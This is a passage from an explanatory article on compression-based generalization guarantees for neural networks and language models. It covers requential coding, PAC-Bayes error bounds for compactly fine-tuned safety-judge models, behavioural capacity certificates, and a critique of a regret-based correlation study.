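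Qiu and colleagues compute the code length without the slow search for a suitable candidate. They draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same distribution of training batches as the search would. This takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The length of a real message would vary randomly around the computed value, but they estimate that the difference would be less than 1% for a model with 100 million weights.

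Two refinements shorten the code. The first uses a running average of the teacher's weights, which removes random fluctuations that the student would otherwise have to follow. The second periodically resets the teacher to the student's weights, then trains the teacher on real data until it regains its earlier loss. The student is not updated during this retraining, so it adds no bits.

For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code takes about one bit per weight. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, with V = 50,000 and Σ = 0.1, going from four bits per weight to one lowers the bound on the gap from about 2.1 to 0.66 nats, ignoring any loss from rounding. Qiu and colleagues obtained better guarantees than those for 4-bit rounding, even when they assumed that rounding did not worsen the model.

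The guarantees also improved with model size. On web text split into single characters, with 2 billion training characters, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Random guessing among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats. When the training set instead had 20 characters per weight, the certified gap fell to 0.26 nats for the largest of these models.

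Larger models needed shorter codes to reach the same loss, even though they had up to about a hundred times as many weights. In the experiments with 20 tokens per weight, bits per weight fell steadily with model size, excluding the smallest models. If this trend continued forever, the certified gap would shrink to zero, but the largest models tested had only about a billion weights.

The guarantee covers the student, which learned from the teacher's text and not from the real data, so certifying a model trained in the usual way requires first training a student to imitate it. The code also keeps growing during training, even if the student forgets what it learned early on. Because Qiu and colleagues use Finzi and colleagues' bound, the result still applies only to new tokens in the training contexts.

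### Fewer bits or a lower loss

Stronger compression makes the file smaller but usually raises the training loss. How much to compress depends on the amount of data. Lamb, Torr and Rudner show this in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026), which is about models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They start from an existing safety model and count only the bits that describe its fine-tuning.

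Their smallest adaptation of Llama-Guard-3-8B has one trained number for each of the model's 32 layers. These take 64 bits at 2 bits each. The usual format also stores a 16-bit scale for every layer, which adds 512 bits. Using one scale for the whole model cuts the total from 576 bits to 80.

The next table shows the paper's bound for a judge that gets 10% of its training examples wrong, at the sample sizes of the paper's smallest and largest datasets, Egida and BeaverTails.

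| Description of the fine-tuning | Error bound, 792 examples | Error bound, 300,567 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits (2 bits per number, one scale) | 27% | 10.7% |
| 144 bits (4 bits per number, one scale) | 33% | 10.9% |
| 576 bits (2 bits per number, 32 scales) | 59% | 11.7% |

With 792 examples, going from 4 bits to 2 improves the bound by 6 percentage points, enough to justify a somewhat higher training error. With 300,567 examples, the same change improves it by only 0.2 points, which even a small loss of accuracy cancels out. Lamb and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that, on average, 2 bits gave the best guarantees on their two small datasets and 4 bits on the two large ones.

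On BeaverTails, the guaranteed error of the most compact judges was between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the base model. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains many more numbers, gave no useful guarantee because its descriptions took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. But the compact judges' test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

If all we want is a guarantee, holding out some data can work better than compression. If we hold out a fifth of the 792 examples and the judge gets 10% of those wrong, a simple test bound puts its true error below about 17%, compared with 27% from the compression bound. Lamb and colleagues prefer compression because it leaves all the labels for training and shows which properties of the fine-tuning affect the bound.

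The bit count can also be lowered without changing the model. Many different files can produce the same predictions, and in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (September 2026) add up the prior probabilities of all of them. In one of their examples, a small task has 1,024 equally likely implementations, so naming one takes 10 bits. Three of them make the same predictions on every input, so naming their shared behaviour takes only log₂(1,024/3), or about 8.4 bits.

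In six runs on small language models with four layers, the method gave loss bounds between 0.60 and 0.66 bits per predicted token, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 for an ordinary compressed file. It saved about 3,100 to 3,200 bits when the models rounded their intermediate results to 4 bits, but only about 1,450 to 1,550 when they rounded to 8 bits. Coarser rounding hides more differences between weights, so more files behave identically. These guarantees cover new draws from a fixed, finite collection of texts.

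Other terms in the bound can offset this saving. If we know only that two files agree on the training examples, we need fresh inputs to check whether they agree elsewhere, and the bound must include the uncertainty of that check. The group of files may also have a higher average training loss than the chosen file. Eamaz and Soltanalian derive a break-even rule for how many bits the method must save to make up for both effects and a slightly larger confidence term.

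### Do short codes explain generalization?

The counting argument explains why a compressed model with a short code that fits its training data also works on new data, but not why training finds models that compress well.

Moderate compressibility is not evidence that a network will generalize, because a network that has memorized random labels can be moderately compressed too. Zhou and colleagues trained a 56-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with varying fractions of the labels replaced by random ones. The network reached 100% training accuracy at every fraction, and removing half its weights barely reduced that accuracy, even when all the labels were random. The networks differed only after further pruning, when those trained on more random labels lost accuracy faster.

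Random labels for 40,000 images in ten classes contain about 133,000 bits. Half the weights of a network with about 850,000 weights take over 13 million bits at 32-bit precision, which is more than enough to memorize every label. A network's compressed size is therefore informative about generalization only if it is small compared with the information in the labels.

In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues used much stronger compression and found a clear difference. With shuffled labels, no choice of d gave an error bound below 100%. Convolutional networks, which use the arrangement of pixels, normally compress better than fully connected ones, but they compressed worse when the pixels were shuffled. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation between existing networks, because the researchers changed the structure of the data and the compressed size changed as a result.

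Their bounds favoured smaller models, although larger ones often generalize better. Requential coding removes this conflict, at least for the models that Qiu and colleagues tested. The code also gets longer when a model memorizes its training data. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the code grew so much that the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

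The reverse, that a model which generalizes must have a short code, does not follow, and Lotfi and colleagues explicitly do not claim it. For example, filling unused parts of a network with random numbers would make its file longer without changing any prediction.

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reported a strong correlation between a measure of description length and the generalization gap. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, varying the depth, batch size, dropout and weight decay. They calculated the length of a prequential code for the labels, without compressing any files, and subtracted the final network's total training loss. The difference, called the regret, had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap on CIFAR-10 and similarly strong correlations on CIFAR-100. An estimate of the information stored in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in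 loss and 0.08 with the gap in error.

I don't think we can learn much about codes from these correlations. To calculate the regret, Yang and colleagues split the training data into 40 blocks, trained on the first few, and measured the loss on the next block, which the network had not yet been trained on. The regret is therefore a sum of losses on new data minus a training loss. This is very close to a generalization gap measured during training, so I would expect it to predict the final gap.

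They also prove that the regret is, on average, at least as large as a certain description length of the weights. The proof needs a condition that nobody can check directly for real networks, but three of the CIFAR-100 networks clearly violated it. Those networks had barely learned their training data, and their regret was negative, which is impossible for a description length.

Their generalization theorem also doesn't connect the regret to a useful guarantee. For deterministic training, the theorem pools the training and test examples, and its code has to record which ones were used for training. That record is enough to describe a labelling that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example, so the bound always allows a test error of 100%, even if the regret is zero.
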